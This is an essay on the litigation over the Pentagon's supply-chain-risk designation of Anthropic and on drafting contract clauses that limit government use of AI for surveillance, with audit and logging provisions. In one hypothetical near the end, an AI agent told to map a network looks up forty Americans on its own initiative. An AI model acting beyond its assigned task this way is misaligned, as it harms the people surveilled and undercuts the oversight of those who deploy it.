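The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin was not persuaded by its argument that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The measures came the day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".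 Government lawyers also wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract gave the department. Lin took this as a concession that the company would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the terms.

The due process violation was simpler. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. Notice would probably have mattered, because Michael's memo rested on the belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government later dropped. Lin relied partly on *Hesai v. Department of Defense* (2026), a nine-day-old D.C. Circuit decision about a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court held that, unless there is a particular need for urgency, the government has to show such a company its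 unclassified evidence and hear its reply before applying the label.

Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had misused Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, plant malicious functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. An official in charge of intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order to the military's suppliers.

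Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also got no ruling against several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

The D.C. Circuit had signaled its view in April by refusing to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the department gets AI during a war. Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May.

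On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the exclusion, holding that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a national security risk in its systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Most of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. The majority used ordinary definitions, under which to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The question was therefore "what Anthropic does, not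 why", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority's reading has some textual support. "Maliciously" modifies only one item on the list, and Congress wouldn't have needed the word if the whole list already required malice. But courts usually interpret a general word at the end of a list of specific acts in light of those acts, and the acts here look like espionage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind contradicts the dictionary meaning.

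### Why the two courts disagreed

| Question | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What did the court review? | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Why did officials act? | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of contract terms |
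| Did Anthropic have to get notice first? | Yes, nothing was urgent | No, the department could act at once |

The different wording explains a good deal, because a judge can think that Anthropic is not an "adversary" and still think that it might "manipulate" a product, as the majority understands that word.

The two courts drew on different parts of the same record. Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's restrictive terms and also about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin emphasized the second complaint. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit emphasized the first and concluded that the designation came from the company's refusal to agree to terms, not from its speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned the retaliation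 claim in March.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it or why a boot maker should have to. Lin was judging those broader measures along with the designation, so the evidence of punishment was stronger in her case. The D.C. Circuit majority was also more willing to trust the department, writing that national security questions call for "more deference". Lin accepted that courts owe deference but not that it amounts to "a blank check".

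The rulings on notice are harder to reconcile. Section 4713 normally gives a company a chance to respond, but an agency head may delay this in an urgent case, and the majority let Hegseth do so. Yet the Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael emailed Amodei on March 4 that a deal was "very close". Neither fact fits an emergency that left no time to hear from the company.

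### Judge Henderson's warning

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as a defense against "nefarious actors" who work "through deceptive means", and Anthropic was not one. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions on an article's functioning" poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product if the department finds those restrictions unreasonable.

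This is a serious problem for anyone trying to write a binding restriction. A vendor that can detect and stop a forbidden use has what the four tests require, but it also fits Henderson's description. For example, Flexera, the program that was supposed to count the Navy's copies of Bitmanagement's software, controls how a product runs and blocks users beyond the licensed number. Under the majority's definitions, that is manipulation, and the company is safe only as long as the Navy considers the limit reasonable and the product harmless to national security.

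The department's opinion of a vendor matters more than how much the vendor can control. OpenAI, if it runs its own filters as it says, has far more control than Anthropic had, but the department agreed to OpenAI's terms. A signed agreement helps a vendor, but the protection may not last. The department had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions since 2024 before deciding they were intolerable.

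Among vendors with usage policies, the danger Henderson warns of is greatest for those whose products are good enough that the agency's contractors want to keep using them. An agency has to find a national security risk and defend that finding in court, and it has little reason to go to the trouble if it can switch suppliers.

### Appeals and possible legislation

On October 13 Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major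 cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's March order, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

Until a higher court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it may not stop the boot maker from using Claude for shoppers' emails. Until then, civilian agencies also don't have to obey Trump's order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's for the next vendor, because an agency that wants to exclude a supplier can choose Section 4713, and the supplier then has to sue in the D.C. Circuit, which adopted the broad reading.

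Congress could change that in the annual defense bill by forbidding the department to designate a domestic company because it declined contract terms. Such a rule would have covered Michael's memo, which cites Anthropic's terms as a reason. But the rule would apply only when the refusal was a reason for the designation, and in its next memo the department could instead cite the unpredictability of AI, which applies to every lab. Congress would do better to change the definition in Section 4713 so that "manipulate" excludes limits that a vendor has openly stated in its contract. The department could fairly object that a vendor might state its limits openly and still misuse its access, so the exclusion should cover only the stated limits.

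### Who should set the limits?

Trump administration officials hold that elected leaders and their commanders must decide among the lawful uses of a weapon or tool. Trump wrote that the decision belongs to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth wrote that it does not belong to "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the department's side in the D.C. Circuit, makes a more careful case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that a supplier of AI that missions depend on should not keep control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a military can hardly plan operations around different rules for each supplier. The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful",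 because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what it covers.

Anthropic holds that a seller may refuse to sell for some uses. It says that it has never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and that it offered to help the department move to another supplier. This is a modest claim, and Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree over whether a company may sell most of a product and withhold the rest. Sellers routinely do this, but it becomes harder to defend if only two or three companies make the best models and all withhold the same uses, because their private decisions would then work much like public policy.

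Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman criticizes both sides' reliance on the contract, which she calls "regulation by contract," and argues that limits on AI use belong in statutes. A contract binds only the parties and changes whenever they renegotiate, and in the Pentagon's case most of the text is secret. Congress would have to debate a statute openly, and the statute would apply whichever lab's model an agency used. Amodei's own complaint that surveillance law has not caught up with AI seems to lead to the same conclusion. But in April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI, and until Congress acts, contracts are the only place to put limits stricter than current law.

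The courts have settled only part of this argument. Neither ruling requires the department to buy a product on terms it dislikes. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. A vendor that insists on strict limits can therefore lose the sale.

A seller also keeps the right to refuse, because neither court ordered Anthropic to supply anything, but the consequences of refusing are now uncertain. Lin's ruling protects a vendor that argues for its limits in public, at least when officials leave as much evidence of their anger as Hegseth and Trump did. Retaliation by a quieter administration would be harder to prove. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the refusal itself can support an exclusion that extends to the vendor's work on other companies' contracts. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor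 Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing their disputes with the department. Outsiders would then learn less about such restrictions, since they learned of Anthropic's mainly because the company talked about them.

In Tillipman's view, the rulings don't settle what an agency may do with AI, because both judges were considering what it may do to a supplier. A statute could make part of the dispute unnecessary. For example, requiring a warrant for purchased location records would narrow what "all lawful uses" covers and give a lab less reason to refuse the phrase.

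## How would an enforceable restriction be written?

Congress has not passed a warrant rule for purchased data, so a vendor that wants a limit stricter than current law has to write it into a contract. Suppose an agency offers this sentence: "Consistent with applicable law, the System shall not be intentionally used for mass surveillance." It resembles the ban that OpenAI accepted in March, and it does badly on all four tests. It doesn't specify whose use it covers. An outsider would have to decide what "mass" means and what the user intended. It also gives the vendor no way to learn of a breach or act on one.

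The stronger version below is an illustration, not legal advice. A real clause would depend on the agency, the purchasing route and the vendor's bargaining power. There seems to be no published model clause for limiting what a government does with AI, but three kinds of published text contain language worth copying.

### Published models

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that public bodies can attach to a contract. They require the system to keep logs and allow the buyer to audit the supplier once a year, interview its staff and visit its offices. A supplier that doesn't fix a defect by the deadline is automatically in default.

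These duties fall on the supplier. The buyer describes the system's "Intended Purpose" in an annex, and the clauses define misuse as use outside that purpose. But no clause forbids the buyer from misusing the system. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses deliberately contain no substantive limits on how anyone uses AI. The Commission calls the text a working document, and no dispute over it seems to have become public. A drafter can still use the audit article by swapping the parties, so that the supplier can audit the buyer.

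When a developer publishes a model's weights under a responsible AI license, the license binds anyone who uses the model and forbids certain uses, such as harassment or making malware. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found these licenses on about 12 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", because scanning code can show that a program uses a model but may not show what for. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* makes a similar point about use outside the developer's own platform.

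There seems to be no public court case enforcing one of these licenses. The licenses probably deter large companies most, because their lawyers read them. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, sketched a stronger license. It would require developers who build on a model to bind their own users to the use limits and report suspected violations up the licensing chain. It would also let people harmed by a misuse enforce the limits.

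Some American cities restrict the government buyer directly. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance generally required departments to get a written policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before buying or using a new surveillance technology. People affected by a violation can sue if the city doesn't correct it within 30 days of a written complaint, and the city pays their legal costs if they win.

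Lawsuits under such ordinances have had little success so far. During the George Floyd protests in 2020, San Francisco police used a business district's 300 cameras for eight days without the board's permission. EFF and the ACLU sued, but the trial court held that a "grace period" in the ordinance covered the surveillance because the police had once monitored a few of the cameras for 24 hours. The groups also lost on appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A second suit, by the nonprofit Secure Justice, was still pending in fall 2025. In San Diego, plaintiffs sued over police cameras in places the city council had not approved, KPBS (2024) reported. Oakland reached a settlement over license plate readers in 2024, but Secure Justice went back to court a year later, alleging that the city had violated the settlement (Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse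 of License Plate Readers* (2025)).

The San Francisco Controller's Office reported other weaknesses in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). No office was responsible for monitoring compliance, and the city was still using 31 technologies from before the ordinance without an approved policy, 22 of which belonged to the police. In 2024 voters let the police use a new technology for a year before proposing a policy. In October 2024 the police began a trial of GPS trackers that officers fire at cars. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved their use in April 2026, in *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices*.

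### The clause in eight steps

The first change replaces "mass surveillance" alone with named operations and types of data.

> 1. The Agency shall not use the System for mass surveillance. This includes using sensitive records that cover more than 1,000 protected persons to identify people, link records about a person, score people, or infer anyone's religion, politics or health.

Naming specific acts lets an outsider tell whether the Agency broke the ban, and the word "includes" means the general ban still covers acts nobody foresaw. The contract would define sensitive records as location, travel, financial, health, browsing and communications records, whether the Agency bought them or already held them. For borderline records, it could borrow a phrase from San Francisco's ordinance, information "capable of being associated with" an individual, which should cover advertising IDs. Protected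 persons would be anyone in the United States and U.S. persons abroad. The limit of 1,000 comes from the Justice Department's rule on bulk sales of location data. It would count everyone whose records the System searches over twelve months, even if the searches return few names.

The Agency will need exceptions, and the contract should define them in advance so that officers don't have to call the vendor. Reasonable exceptions would cover people who consent, court orders that name a person or a specific place and time, and documented threats to life at a particular place. The threat exception could follow San Francisco's emergency rule, under which a department must stop within seven days and report within 60. The police there filed two of six such reports late, so someone should be assigned to follow up on them. The contract should also state that using an exception once doesn't authorize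 later uses, or the Agency could claim a grace period like San Francisco's.

The second change removes "intentionally".

> 2. This ban applies whatever the user intended, and every step an AI agent takes counts as an act of the person who instructed it. The Vendor may not act on a violation that occurred despite reasonable precautions if, within ten days of finding it, the Agency deletes the results about protected persons, stops work based on them and tells the auditor. The Agency shall check a random sample of results every month.

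An outsider now needs only a record of what the System did, and the monthly check makes breaches easier to discover.

The third change deals with "consistent with applicable law", which the Agency could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

> 3. This ban applies even where the law permits the use. Any reference in this clause to a law or policy means the text attached to this contract, as it stood on the date of signature, unless a later version is stricter.

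The clause still relies on outside law for terms such as "U.S. person". Attaching a copy of that law lets a judge see exactly which words apply, and it stops the Agency from changing the ban by rewriting a directive.

The fourth change makes the ban reach the actual user and protects it from the rest of the contract.

> 4. This clause prevails over every other term, including any term that permits all lawful uses. Enforcing it does not count as control over the Agency's operations. The Agency shall not let another office or a contractor use the System, or use it on their behalf, unless they have accepted this clause. The developer of the model may enforce this clause directly.

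Laperruque asked what would stop intelligence agencies, which OpenAI's contract excludes, from having other parts of the department run tasks for them. The words "on their behalf" are meant to prevent that. The risk is real. San Francisco's police admitted getting around the city's facial recognition ban six times, after a report that they had asked neighboring forces to run searches (Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*).

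The companies between the lab and the Agency need duties too. GSA's June draft, as Crowell & Moring explained, separated the company that develops a model from those that host it, adapt it and deliver the finished product. A contract could use those roles and require each company to report suspected violations to the developer, as Mitchell suggested. It needs to state the developer's right to enforce explicitly because courts rarely let outsiders enforce a government contract.

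The fifth change gives the vendor a way to discover a breach.

> 5. The System shall record every task, the office that ran it, the records it used and each step an agent took. The Agency may turn off filters that block requests, but not this record. Every six months, a security-cleared auditor chosen by both parties shall read a sample weighted toward risky tasks and tell the Vendor only whether the Agency complied.

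The EU clauses allow an extra audit after a substantial modification of the system, which would suit a contract under which the vendor replaces the model every few months. They also make the buyer pay for the auditor and reimburse the supplier's costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed. Under the same rule, a vendor auditing the Agency would pay for the audit and cover the Agency's costs unless the Agency had broken the clause. The contract should also state that the audit is part of performing the contract, because GSA's final clause allows access to government data only as performance requires.

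The sixth change adds a check between audits.

> 6. Every six months an official named in this contract shall search the record for the acts listed in paragraph 1 and certify in writing whether any violation occurred.

Certification also helps with discovery, mainly by making compliance one person's job, which San Francisco never did.

The last two changes give a breach a consequence.

> 7. If the auditor reports a breach, the Vendor may notify the Agency in writing. If the Agency has not corrected the breach within 30 days, the Vendor may suspend service to the responsible office, despite any duty to keep working during a dispute, but may not interrupt an operation already under way.
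>
> 8. If a certificate is more than 30 days late, permission to use the System on sensitive records ends until the certificate arrives.

The notice and the chance to fix the problem are similar to what GSA's June draft gave vendors, so the Agency would find the procedure familiar. The auditor decides whether a breach happened, which protects the Agency from a vendor that acts on a newspaper story. The expiry rule applies without proof of misuse, and the Agency's payroll and translation work would continue.

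### Three cases

In the first case, a military command buys a foreign region's location records and has the System profile suspected weapons couriers. If it filters nothing, it breaks the clause even if it later deletes the Americans' profiles, because it took no precautions. If it first removes the phones that look American, it can delete the few American profiles that remain and carry on. The clause doesn't specify how good the filter has to be. The parties would do better to list the filtering steps than to require the filter to remove, say, 95 percent of Americans, because location records don't show citizenship and nobody could measure that percentage.

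The Army security office's mosque query is an easier case. The System identified people and linked their records, both of which the clause covers, and it searched far more than 1,000 people to do so. No exception applies on those facts, but the clause would allow the query if a judge signed an order for that building and that month.

In the third case, an AI agent told to map a network looks up forty Americans on its own initiative. The clause treats the lookups as the analyst's acts, so the Agency can't claim that nobody chose them. But the clause doesn't make clear whether forty lookups exceed its limit of 1,000. If the agent used a database of 3 million Americans' call records, the vendor will count 3 million people and the Agency will count forty. The vendor's reading is too broad, because looking up a single suspect would then count as mass surveillance. A drafter could instead count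 only the people an agent looks up on its own initiative, added up for each office over a year. The office would then break the ban on its twenty-sixth such task of the year, assuming forty new people each time.

The clause has other gaps. The Agency could call almost anything an "operation already under way", so that exception needs a time limit. The general ban on "mass surveillance" is still vague for acts that aren't on the list. The clause also may not apply if the Agency identifies people with other software and gives the System only their names.

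### What the clause costs

The agency will most likely refuse. The Pentagon already has eight vendors on looser terms. A civilian agency buying through GSA is more likely to agree, since GSA dropped its own lawful-purpose license. Even a willing agency would have to pay for logging, give up some useful searches and admit its mistakes to an auditor.

An agency may also see the clause as a veto. The vendor grants no exceptions and doesn't decide whether a breach occurred, which should address the complaint about having to call an executive during an operation. But the vendor can still suspend an office's service, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a power to deny service can count as a security risk. A vendor that fears exclusion more than misuse could drop the suspension right and keep the expiry rule, which takes effect only if the agency misses a deadline.

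Precise text also goes out of date. The list of sensitive records reflects what brokers sell in 2026, and a limit of 1,000 people may look odd once agents routinely search millions of records to answer simple questions. Reviewing the definitions every year could keep them current. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and its own officials. That group could do some of the reviewing. But a review can also weaken a restriction. San Francisco amended its ordinance twice in 2024, once to exempt some police tools and once to require reports every two years instead of every year. The old definitions should therefore stay in force until both sides sign new ones.

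### A shorter version

A vendor with little leverage could ask for three sentences:

> The Agency shall not use the System to identify people in the United States from purchased location records without a court order, whatever else this contract allows. Every six months, an official named in this contract shall certify compliance in writing. If a certificate is more than 30 days late, permission to use the System on such records is suspended until the certificate arrives.

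An agency could accept this more easily, because no outsider reads its logs and the vendor never judges its conduct. The text is clear enough for an outsider to apply, and it covers the mosque query. It doesn't cover the command's foreign dataset, because the Americans in it are abroad, or the agent's lookups, because they involve call records. It also leaves out bank, travel and browsing data, and it doesn't bind other offices that borrow the System.

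The largest loss is the auditor, because without one the vendor would learn of a breach only if the official found it and reported it honestly. If the vendor can win one more term, it should probably be the tamper-proof log, even if nobody outside the agency may read it at first, because an inspector general or a judge could check the certificates later.
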